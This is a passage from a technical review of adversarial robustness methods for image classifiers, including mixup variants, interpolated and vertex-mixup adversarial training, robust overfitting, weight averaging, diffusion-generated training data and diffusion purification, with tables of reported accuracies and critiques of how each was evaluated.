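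Noisy mixup sometimes replaces one of the two images with pure random noise, which has its own label, "none". This escapes the limits of the span. A noise image has components in every direction, so in the example of the line, mixing a data point with noise gives points above and below the axis. Training can then penalise the vertical weight. Yang and colleagues attacked both kinds of network with twenty steps of PGD:

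| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 25.7% | 11.7% |

The improvement is in the direction expected from the span argument, but it is small compared with the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under a twenty-step attack at 8/255. It also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points at the larger budget. On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup kept only 1.5% accuracy at 8/255. These results come from a single attack, so even the modest figures may be too high.

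### Mixing at test time

Mixup inference applies the averaging when the network classifies an image. Pang and colleagues blend the input $x$ with random clean images $s_k$ and average the network's predictions over the $N$ blends:

$$\hat F(x) = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} F\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k\big).$$

One version takes the clean images from the class that the network predicted for $x$, and another takes them from all the other classes. The argument for robustness is that blending shrinks the perturbation by the factor $\lambda$ and moves it to points the attacker did not design it for.

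Shrinking the perturbation achieves little by itself. If $\lambda = 0.6$, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255, but the evidence for the correct class shrinks as well. For a linear score, the blended result is 0.6 times the score of $x$ plus a term from the clean images, so the perturbation is as large relative to the original score as before. Any real benefit must come from moving the perturbation, which works only if the attacker does not take the blending into account.

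Most of the published tests assumed this. Mixup inference raised the accuracy of the mixup-trained CIFAR-10 network from 3.1% to 18.3% against 200 steps of PGD computed on the undefended network, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage points. The accuracy of a more robust network, trained with both mixup and adversarial training, rose from 42.5% to 63.3%. Pang and colleagues also tried an attack that took the defence into account, and the more robust network still reached roughly 57%.

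*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found a flaw in that second attack, which generated several complete adversarial perturbations and then averaged them. If the individual perturbations fail, their average is unlikely to succeed. The paper's own attack instead passed the gradient through the whole blending procedure and averaged it over the blends at each of 50 PGD steps. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, about the same as the 42.5% without mixup inference, and more steps or repetitions would probably have reduced it further.

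The re-evaluation used only the stronger base network. For a network trained by mixup alone, the corresponding accuracy without the defence is 3.1%, so if the defence adds as little to that network, its accuracy would still be close to zero.

### Does mixing make networks less robust?

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that earlier studies always combined mixing with classical augmentation, such as flips and rotations, and used a single setting for how often to apply mixing. The researchers compared five methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: mixup, manifold mixup, CutMix (which pastes a piece of one image into another), CutOut (which blanks out part of an image), and, for CIFAR-10 only, adding images from a diffusion model. They tested each method with and without classical augmentation, altering between 10% and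 100% of the training images.

Mixup, manifold mixup and CutMix, used without classical augmentation, made networks clearly less robust to PGD than training with no augmentation, and applying them more often reduced robustness further. Also without classical augmentation, CutOut reduced robustness slightly and the generated images made little difference. Classical augmentation alone improved robustness greatly. Adding mixup, manifold mixup or CutMix to it reduced this improvement, but each of the five methods combined with classical augmentation still gave more robust networks than no augmentation.

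This contradicts the FGSM results, and the choice of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also used very small perturbation budgets, 1/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.1 in $L_2$, chosen to be just large enough to reveal differences between networks. The experiments therefore rank networks that are all fragile, and the gains from classical augmentation do not imply robustness at 8/255.

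They also measured how often a network's predicted label changes at random points a fixed small distance from a test image. Mixup made such changes more common, which they describe as a rougher decision function, while Yang and colleagues had found that mixup produced thicker boundaries. Both findings can be true, because thickness depends on how steeply the probabilities change along an adversarial direction, and they can change gently even when the boundary is close to many images.

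Studies also disagree about whether mixup removes the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Yang and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations made on a mixup-trained network. A new network trained on these perturbed images learned less about ordinary images than one trained on perturbations from a normally trained network, which they take as a sign that mixup removes fragile features. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues compared augmented images with two sets built by Ilyas's team, one of robust features and one of fragile features. Mixup and CutMix images were the most similar to the fragile set.

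Mixup's mixed labels might encourage a network to rely on faint patterns. When $\lambda = 0.97$, the second image is almost invisible, yet the loss is lowest if the network detects it and gives its class a probability of 3%. This trains the network to pick up traces that a person would miss. Yang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it looks, because perturbations made on a mixup-trained network may contain fewer useful features or may transfer less well to other networks.

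## Combining mixtures with adversarial training

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) adds to the evidence that mixup alone can make a network less robust. In its tests of mixup as a defence against attacks that reconstruct training images from a network, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 8.7 to 11.8 percentage points at a perturbation budget of only 0.0005. Several groups have therefore combined mixing with adversarial training, which constrains the network in directions that mixup does not.

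Adversarial training has a different limitation, because it covers only small regions around the training images. With a budget of 8/255, a perturbed CIFAR-10 image is at most 1.7 from the original, a small fraction of the typical distance between two images. Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, point out that a network can learn to classify nearly all perturbed training images correctly and still fail on about half of the perturbed test images. Mixing adds training points between images, but only on the straight lines that join them, and a new photograph is unlikely to lie on one.

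### Interpolated adversarial training

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, apply mixing to both clean and perturbed images. Each update has four steps:

1. Mix a batch of clean images and their labels, and compute the loss.
2. Attack each original image in the batch separately, with seven steps of PGD at 8/255.
3. Mix the attacked images with one another, mix their original labels in the same way, and compute the loss.
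4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

The mixing can be plain mixup or manifold mixup. The adversarial training they compare it with also uses both clean and attacked images, so mixing is the only difference. They report the following accuracies for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Mixup | 96.8% | 67.4% | 0.7% |
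| Adversarial | 87.7% | 58.1% | 45.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial, mixup | 93.6% | 66.2% | 45.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial, manifold mixup | 93.5% | 64.8% | 44.8% |

Adversarial training raised the error on clean images from 4.43% to 12.32%, a relative increase of 178.1%. Interpolated adversarial training, which adds mixing, raised it to 6.45%, a relative increase of 45.5%. Accuracy under PGD stayed the same, so mixing improved only clean accuracy. Of the clean images that each network classified correctly, 51% were still classified correctly under PGD after adversarial training and 48% after interpolated adversarial training. On SVHN, the same kind of network lost five points of accuracy under PGD with mixup but none with manifold mixup.

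Lamb and colleagues suggest that mixing improves clean accuracy by making the network discard irrelevant detail. They froze each trained network and fitted a small classifier to its features, using 10,000 images with random labels. The classifier could fit 92% of these labels after ordinary training, 97% after adversarial training and 71% after interpolated adversarial training with manifold mixup. The features learned with mixing therefore carried less information that distinguishes individual images, but this does not establish that losing this information caused the higher accuracy.

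They also prove a version of Zhang, Deng and colleagues' theorem about mixup for images that have already been attacked. It has the same limitation, which is that the extra protection shrinks as the decision boundary gets closer.

### Checks for gradient masking, and stronger attacks

Lamb and colleagues made four checks for gradient masking. PGD was always stronger than FGSM. Perturbations made on one network did less damage when transferred to another. With a budget of 50/255, the attack succeeded on every image. At 5/255, increasing PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 raised the error of a smaller mixup-trained network only from 45.0% to 45.6%.

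These checks make severe masking unlikely, but a stronger attack at the full budget gave a less favourable result. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, wrote their own version of the method and attacked it at 8/255 from several random starting points. For a wide network, they found:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
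|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.9% | 46.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Interpolated adversarial | 92.6% | 45.0% | 36.6% | 36.4% |

The interpolated network lost eight points between 10 and 100 steps, while the other lost two, so PGD seems to have more trouble maximising the interpolated network's loss. On a smaller network, interpolation lowered the final robust accuracy by about four points. The size of the drop with more steps may depend on the implementation, since the network that Pang and colleagues used as a base for mixup inference lost only about four points between 10 and 200 steps.

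Other comparisons also show a gain mainly in clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, *AugRmixAT* (2022) reports 54.2% clean accuracy for interpolated adversarial training and 47.6% for TRADES with a light penalty. Their accuracies were 11.0% and 11.6% respectively under the CW attack, a version of PGD that compares class scores directly instead of using the cross-entropy. TRADES with a heavier penalty reached 14.9% under CW, but only 43.1% on clean images.

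Training with a smaller perturbation budget is an easy way to raise clean accuracy without mixing, but it loses some robustness. Balaji and colleagues did better by giving each training image its own budget, which grows when the attack on that image fails and shrinks when it succeeds. Their wide network reached 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 46.5% under 1,000 steps of PGD, both higher than with adversarial training.

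Combined scores can hide this difference. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, ranks methods by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. A method that gained six points on clean images and lost six under attack would keep the same score.

### Mixing an image with its own adversarial version

Adversarial vertex mixup does not combine different images. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, find an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ for an image $x$, extend it by a factor $\gamma$, and train on random points along the line

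$$\hat x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)(x + \gamma\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The label becomes less certain along the way. On CIFAR-10, with $\gamma = 2$, the correct class has a probability of 100% at the original image and 10% at the far end, where the other nine classes also have 10% each. Halfway along, at the edge of the attack budget, the correct class still has 55%. The method thus trains the network to lose confidence evenly and to be completely unsure at twice the budget. It makes no use of the gaps between images.

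The uncertain labels are meant to prevent a kind of overfitting that Lee and colleagues analyse in a Gaussian model, where one feature predicts the class strongly and many others predict it weakly. In a small sample, some weak features look strong by chance. Adversarial training then gives the remaining weak features no weight, although small weights on them would work better on new data.

To separate the effect of mixing from that of uncertain labels, Lee and colleagues also tested adversarial training with label smoothing, which gives the correct class a fixed probability below 100%. The table includes the version that uses 80%:

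| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.9% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 87.3% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |

The gain over adversarial training falls from 12 points under PGD to 6 under CW, and label smoothing alone provides about half of those 6. Lee and colleagues accept that the method may not withstand attacks unlike the one used in training. They published at about the same time as AutoAttack and did not test the method against it, so their results don't show how much of the gain would survive that attack.

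The warning signs are stronger when Lee and colleagues combine the method with feature scattering, another way of generating training perturbations. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 81.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but 69.5% under 100 steps of CW. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was slightly higher under FGSM than on clean images. They attribute this to how the method places its training points, but an attack that raises accuracy is not following a useful gradient.

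A successor, *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training* (2023), reports more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, and similar accuracy under FGSM. The other methods in its comparison were about ten points less accurate under PGD than under FGSM. The comparison uses FGSM, PGD and CW, and results on these attacks are weak support for such a high figure.

### Attacking the mixture

Interpolated adversarial training attacks images before mixing them, which weakens the perturbations. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis and an attack with a budget of 0.1 moves the blue point $(1,0)$ to $(0.9,-0.1)$ and the red point $(-1,0)$ to $(-0.9,0.1)$. A mixture with weights 0.7 and 0.3 is then at $(0.36,-0.04)$, which is off the axis by less than half the budget. With equal weights, the two perturbations cancel. If two images have unrelated perturbations of $\pm\epsilon$ per value,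 mixing them equally leaves about half of the values unperturbed.

One alternative is to mix first and attack the mixture. Bunk and colleagues propose a third method, adversarially optimised mixup, which perturbs both original images together so as to cause the largest error at the point

$$x_m = \lambda(x_i+\delta_i) + (1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j).$$

The full version also lets the attack adjust the mixing weight $\lambda$. They compared these methods using a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and a faster version of AutoAttack:

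| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Joint attack, fixed $\lambda$ | 80.5% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Joint attack, adjustable $\lambda$ | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

The full method still improves accuracy under AutoAttack, but the gain shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.4, and clean accuracy falls by 3.5 points. The complete AutoAttack gave almost the same result, 48.6%, and its gradient-free part produced few further errors, so there is little sign of gradient masking. On a larger network, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.0% to 52.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 85.0%.

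With a fixed $\lambda$, the joint attack searches the same region as an attack on the mixture, although Bunk and colleagues argue that it can search a larger one. If each value in $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ is at most $\epsilon$, so is each value in their weighted average, and changing both images by the same amount reaches every point in that range. Only an adjustable $\lambda$ extends the search. The one-point advantage of the joint attack with fixed $\lambda$ may therefore come from different random starting points or from chance.

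The "attack, then mix" row is for training without the clean batch that Lamb and colleagues use. Clean accuracy did not improve, and it did not improve on CIFAR-100 either. This suggests that interpolated adversarial training gets its higher clean accuracy mostly from mixing clean images, and that mixing attacked images adds little.

### Mixing latent codes

All of these methods mix pixels or the classifier's hidden states. *Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup* (2023) mixes latent codes, so that the combined images look more like real ones. It either averages the codes of two images or uses a binary mask to take some numbers from one code and the rest from the other. The classifier then trains on the resulting images with mixed labels.

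The aim is robustness to both off-manifold and on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a ten-class version of ImageNet. The paper calls its results competitive with leading mixup methods. Matching those methods is a low standard for off-manifold attacks, and it gives no reason to expect as much robustness under AutoAttack as adversarial training provides. Realistic mixtures are also designed to stay near the manifold, so they may do as little against ordinary attacks as on-manifold adversarial training did.

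### Robust overfitting

Comparisons between kinds of adversarial training depend heavily on when training stops. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate and dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on perturbed training images was still falling. They call this robust overfitting, and also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

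A simple remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on a few held-out images. With it, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, whose published result also relied on stopping early. Rice and colleagues then tested whether other methods could do better on a smaller network:

| Added to adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, end of training | Best during training |
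|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| 500,000 extra photographs | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Mixup reduced overfitting, but its final result was worse than that of early stopping, and even its best version beat early stopping by only 0.4 points. The implementation mixes examples first and then attacks them. Bunk and colleagues also found that this order was no better than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

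Robust overfitting also affects how to read the earlier results. Lamb and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data and reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150, as Rice and colleagues did in the run that overfitted. The robustness of their adversarially trained network had therefore probably fallen well below its peak, so matching it is a weaker result than it seems. The results for adversarial vertex mixup have a similar problem. In Lee and colleagues' curves, the robustness of plain adversarial training falls from the middle of training onwards, while that of their method keeps rising. Early stopping may therefore provide some of the same advantage.

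### Weight averaging, and why CutMix does better

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that mixing is more useful when combined with weight averaging. This keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta .$$

The copy is roughly an average of the weights over the last thousand steps, and it replaces the trained weights at test time. If the network's output changes almost linearly over that range of weights, using the copy is equivalent to averaging the predictions of many networks.

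Averaging predictions helps most when the networks are equally good but make different errors. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions of a network from a single training run with CutMix. All three had about 53% robust accuracy, but on 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. When a network overfits, its later versions are worse, and including them makes the averaged predictions less accurate. Mixup and CutMix keep robust accuracy from falling late in training, so there are more good versions to average.

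On CIFAR-10, wide networks trained with weight averaging and ordinary random cropping reached 54.4% robust accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack's PGD attacks and another strong targeted attack. Mixup added 0.9 points to this, while CutMix added 3.1 and also raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.1%. A larger network with CutMix reached 60.1% robust accuracy. On a small network, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 50.5% to 52.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.6%.

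*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) develops weight averaging further by interpolating between successive versions of the network during training. On three datasets, it reports accuracy under AutoAttack 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than the best of four other adversarial training methods.

Mixup seems to lag behind CutMix because adversarial training is already hard to fit. Strong mixing produces images far from the originals, so the network underfits, while weak mixing does little to prevent overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues got their best mixup results with weak mixing, at $\alpha = 0.2$. At $\alpha = 1.4$, the value Rice and colleagues had chosen, mixup was slightly worse than cropping alone. CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image.

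Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail, whereas CutMix preserves it within each patch. As evidence, they found that inverting the colours of training images or reducing the number of colour levels also harmed robustness. CutMix may work better because small patches of its images still look like patches of real photographs. Closeness to the data manifold as a whole cannot explain the difference, since a photograph with a large square from another pasted into it is hardly a natural image.

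## Using a learned model of the data to train or to clean inputs

A generative model learns from the training images what plausible images look like, whereas CutMix and mixup build new training points by fixed rules. The model can therefore be used in place of the data manifold, which has no known formula. Researchers use such models to shape the attacks in adversarial training, to supply extra training images, and to clean an input before classifying it (purification). The extra images have produced the largest gains in robust accuracy.

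### How a generative model represents the manifold

A decoder that maps $k$ latent numbers to an image defines a surface of at most $k$ dimensions in pixel space. Real images can lie farther from that surface than an attack moves them, as happened with Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder on CIFAR-10.

A diffusion model defines no surface. During training it receives images with added Gaussian noise and learns to predict the originals. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible prediction is

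$$D(x) = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(x),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy images. A good denoiser therefore contains the density gradient that TASER uses, which points back toward the data.

Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the horizontal axis and 0.01 across it. For Gaussian data centred on zero, the best denoiser multiplies each coordinate by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the variance of the data in that direction. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor is 0.99 along the axis and 0.0099 across it. The classifier $t+10s$ mislabels the point $(1,-0.11)$, but the denoiser moves it to $(0.99,-0.001)$, which the classifier labels correctly.

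### Attacking pixels and latent codes together

Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold training attacked only latent codes and gave no protection against ordinary attacks. Dual manifold adversarial training, which Wei-An Lin and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds an attack on pixels:

$$\min_w \sum_n \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x_n+\delta),y_n\big) + \max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta} L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z_n+\zeta)),y_n\big)\Big].$$

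The pixel attack covers every direction within a small distance, while the latent attack covers larger, meaningful changes along the decoder's surface.

In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training on both latent and pixel attacks made the network more robust to latent attacks than training on pixel attacks alone did, but no more robust to the usual pixel attacks.

### Voronoi cells in place of balls

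In theory, nearest-neighbour classifiers need fewer training points than adversarial training does, because they spread labels over regions of a better shape than balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, use those regions for training. Their attack may move an image $x$ anywhere in its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to $x$ than to any other training image:

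$$\operatorname{Vor}(x) = \{x' : \|x-x'\| \le \|z-x'\| \text{ for every other training image } z\}.$$

This method needs no generative model, because the training images serve as the model of the data. It also needs no perturbation budget, because the cells are larger where the classes are farther apart.

With training points at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the cell of the blue point $(1,0)$ is the right half of the plane, which contains $(1,s)$ for every $s$. If $c$ is not zero, the classifier $t+cs$ mislabels some of these points, so training against an attack that can search the whole cell keeps pushing $c$ toward zero.

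Checking the distance to every other training image would be slow, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare each perturbed image only with the ten nearest images from each of the other classes. They stop the attack when its next step would leave the cell. They ignore images of the same class because there is no reason to stop an attack from moving within its own class.

They summarise robustness as average accuracy over a range of budgets. On two flat squares in codimension 500, the average rose from 0.87 with ordinary adversarial training to 0.92 with Voronoi cells. On MNIST it rose from 0.67 to 0.81, and accuracy at a budget of 0.4 rose from 2.6% to 76.3%. But the ordinary adversarially trained network had used a budget of only 0.3. Training it for longer with a budget of 0.4 raised its average to 0.76, so these two changes account for roughly two thirds of the gain on MNIST.

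On CIFAR-10 both methods averaged 0.29. The Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images but more robust to large perturbations. The average probably did not improve because pixel distance is a poor guide to the class of a photograph, as Yu and colleagues noted. A new picture of a cat may therefore fall in the Voronoi cell of a dog picture, where this method trains the network to answer "dog". The tests used only FGSM and a basic iterative version of it, so the MNIST result needs confirmation under stronger attacks.

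### Penalising attacks that leave a class

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* addresses long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. In its main experiments, the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. It argues that attacks on rare classes drift into regions with no supporting data, so effort spent training there is wasted.

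The method measures distance from the manifold in feature space, using the numbers that the network passes to its last layer. For each class $y$, a small generator $G_y$ turns a random code into a list of features. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, the distance is

$$d_y(x) = \min_z \|\phi(x) - G_y(z)\|^2 .$$

A few gradient steps on $z$ approximate the minimum. The attack then balances a higher loss against a greater distance:

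$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[L(f(x+\delta_t),y) - \lambda\, d_y(x+\delta_t)\big]\Big).$$

The pixel budget stays at 8/255. A second regulariser pushes the last layer's weight vectors for the different classes toward equal lengths and equal angles between them. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the two parts gave these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, rare classes |
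|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 56.1% | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| With manifold penalty | 56.3% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| With evenly spaced weights | 56.5% | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| With both | 62.3% | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The manifold penalty alone adds 1.7 points under AutoAttack, with a larger benefit for rare classes. Both parts together add 8.7 points, twice the sum of their separate gains, and the paper does not explain why. For the same setting, the paper reports 34.6% in one table and 31.5% in another.

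Even a reliable gain would be weak evidence about off-manifold directions in pixel space. A successful attack has to change the features, so a large feature distance may only mean that the attack is working. The published training rule for the generators also pairs each random code with an unrelated image of the class. A generator that minimises the resulting loss outputs the class's average features for every code, which would reduce the "manifold" to a single point. The trained generators probably did not collapse completely, because a longer search over codes improved robustness.

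The paper also gives a theorem that bounds robust error by the training objective. The proof adds the distance penalty where the objective subtracts it. The proof also assumes that perturbed images far from the manifold contribute almost nothing to the error because data rarely occur there. But an attacker chooses the input, so their rarity in the data gives no protection.

### Generated images as extra training data

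A simpler approach is to generate many new images and run ordinary adversarial training on them. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, did this for CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 training photographs. The diffusion model generates each image for a requested class, which serves as the image's label. They trained the classifier with TRADES and weight averaging, and 20% to 30% of the images in each batch were real.

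They varied the number of generated images but kept the number of training steps fixed:

| Generated images | AutoAttack, best during training | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting had disappeared by 500,000 images. More images added little at this network size and training length. However, a larger network trained for five times as long on 50 million images reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. The best earlier robust accuracies were 66.11% with images from an older diffusion model and 66.58% with additional real photographs.

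Robust accuracy rose more when the generated images were better, as measured by FID (lower is better). With only five denoising steps per image, the diffusion model's FID was 35.54, but one million of these images still raised robust accuracy to 57.78%. With ten steps, FID fell to 2.48 and robust accuracy rose to 62.81%. With twenty steps, they were 1.82 and 63.35%.

With one million generated images, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues had gained three points from it without generated data. CutMix and generated images both reduce overfitting, so CutMix may add little once there are enough generated images.

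The same generated images have also been used to train classifiers for provable robustness. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) selected one million of them at random. Wang and colleagues had kept only the fifth that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently, which might bias the selection.

### A 2024 record and its limits

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a record at the time, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The network was trained on 500 million images, seven generated for every real one. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. Later in 2024, *MeanSparse*, by Sajjad Amini and colleagues, built on the 73.71% network and reported 75.28%.

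Bartoldson and colleagues chose the sizes of network and dataset with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller training runs. Its basic form is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. The term $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Even for perfect generated images, the fitted $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of only about 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

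The ceiling seems to exist partly because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. On average, they labelled about 64% of them correctly, and they did much better on the unperturbed versions. If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

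Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because neither the human participants nor GPT-4 could reliably recognise the original class. In 39% of these, most of the participants chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The study is small and its participants were not independent, but it suggests that a perturbation limit of 8/255 no longer reliably preserves an image's class when the attack targets a very robust network.

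### More data, or the manifold?

Generated images improve robustness mainly when combined with adversarial training. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that generated images made little difference to the robustness of networks trained without it, and Stutz and colleagues found the same for additional data in general. The diffusion model determines where the training points lie, but the protection in directions normal to the manifold comes from attacking each point in all 3,072 dimensions. In the geometric picture of adversarial training, generated images add balls along the manifold and so fill more of the tube around it.

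Real photographs seem to have a similar effect to generated images. Rice and colleagues gained more than six points under PGD from 500,000 real photographs. Wang and colleagues gained about eight points under AutoAttack from 500,000 generated images. The networks and attacks differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but more data alone could explain both.

The benefit of a lower FID is consistent with both explanations, because images closer to the real distribution are closer to the data manifold and are also better training data for any learning method.

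The experiments support the claim that a learned model of the data distribution is useful for choosing where to apply adversarial training, but they do not show that ordinary classifiers fail because they are unconstrained off the manifold. The diffusion model was trained on no photographs beyond the classifier's own training set, so it helped by filling in plausible images between and around the training images. Mixup is also meant to fill those gaps, using points on straight lines between training images, but it produced a much smaller gain.

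### Purification before diffusion models

Purification alters the classifier's input and leaves the classifier unchanged. If adversarial perturbations push images off the manifold, moving the images back should remove the perturbations' effect, whatever attack produced them.

Defense-GAN, which Pouya Samangouei and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this idea most literally. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Defense-GAN searches for the latent code whose picture is closest to the input, and the classifier labels that picture instead. The picture always lies on the surface formed by the generator's outputs, so a poor generator limits accuracy even on clean images. PixelDefend, which Yang Song and colleagues introduced the same year, uses a model that predicts each pixel from earlier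 ones, and changes pixels to make the image more probable under that model.

Athalye and colleagues examined both defences, among others, in 2018. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) list a robust accuracy of 9% for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 in a later comparison in *NADD*. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of early purifiers to overfitting and the limited quality of their generative models in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*. If they are right, diffusion models should do much better.

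### Adding noise, then removing it

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, has three steps:

1. Shrink the input slightly and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, giving $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$. The time $t$ sets how much noise to add, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t$ grows.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from $t$ to 0, removing a little noise at each step. The standard version also adds a small amount of fresh noise along the way.
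3. Classify the result.

The added noise should mask the perturbation, and the denoiser should then return the image to a region where real images are common. Nie's group proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. The proof does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its class, and with too much noise, a picture of a cat can become a plausible picture of a dog.

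The noise hides the perturbation less well than its size may suggest. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 levels is five times larger than the attack in each colour value, but along the direction of the attack it typically moves the image less than a tenth as far. Matching the attack in that direction would take a standard deviation of 443 levels, which would destroy the image. The defence therefore depends mostly on the denoiser, which has to treat the perturbation as something that does not belong in an image.

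### Re-evaluations of diffusion purification

Nie's group reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but to save memory they approximated the gradient through the many denoising steps. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim used exact gradients, averaged over random draws of the noise, and estimated 46.84%. A separate group found 45.83%. These two lower figures are close to the roughly 44% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network retained under AutoAttack, and far below the accuracy of later adversarially trained networks.

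Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, asked what produces the robustness that remains. They found that purification moved attacked images further from their originals, contrary to the assumption they began with. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ distance to the clean images rose from 1.08 to 3.64, or to 2.81 with a version of the denoiser that adds no random noise. By a standard measure of visual similarity, the purified images were also less like the originals than the attacked images were.

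As a group, purified images came closer to the distribution of clean images, as measured by FID. But the methods and settings that brought them closer were not consistently more robust.

The purifier's randomness changes its output far more than the attack does. When Liu and Wei varied the random draws for one image, the outputs were on average about 3.3 from their centre, compared with 0.24 when they fixed the draws and varied the image within a distance of about 1.

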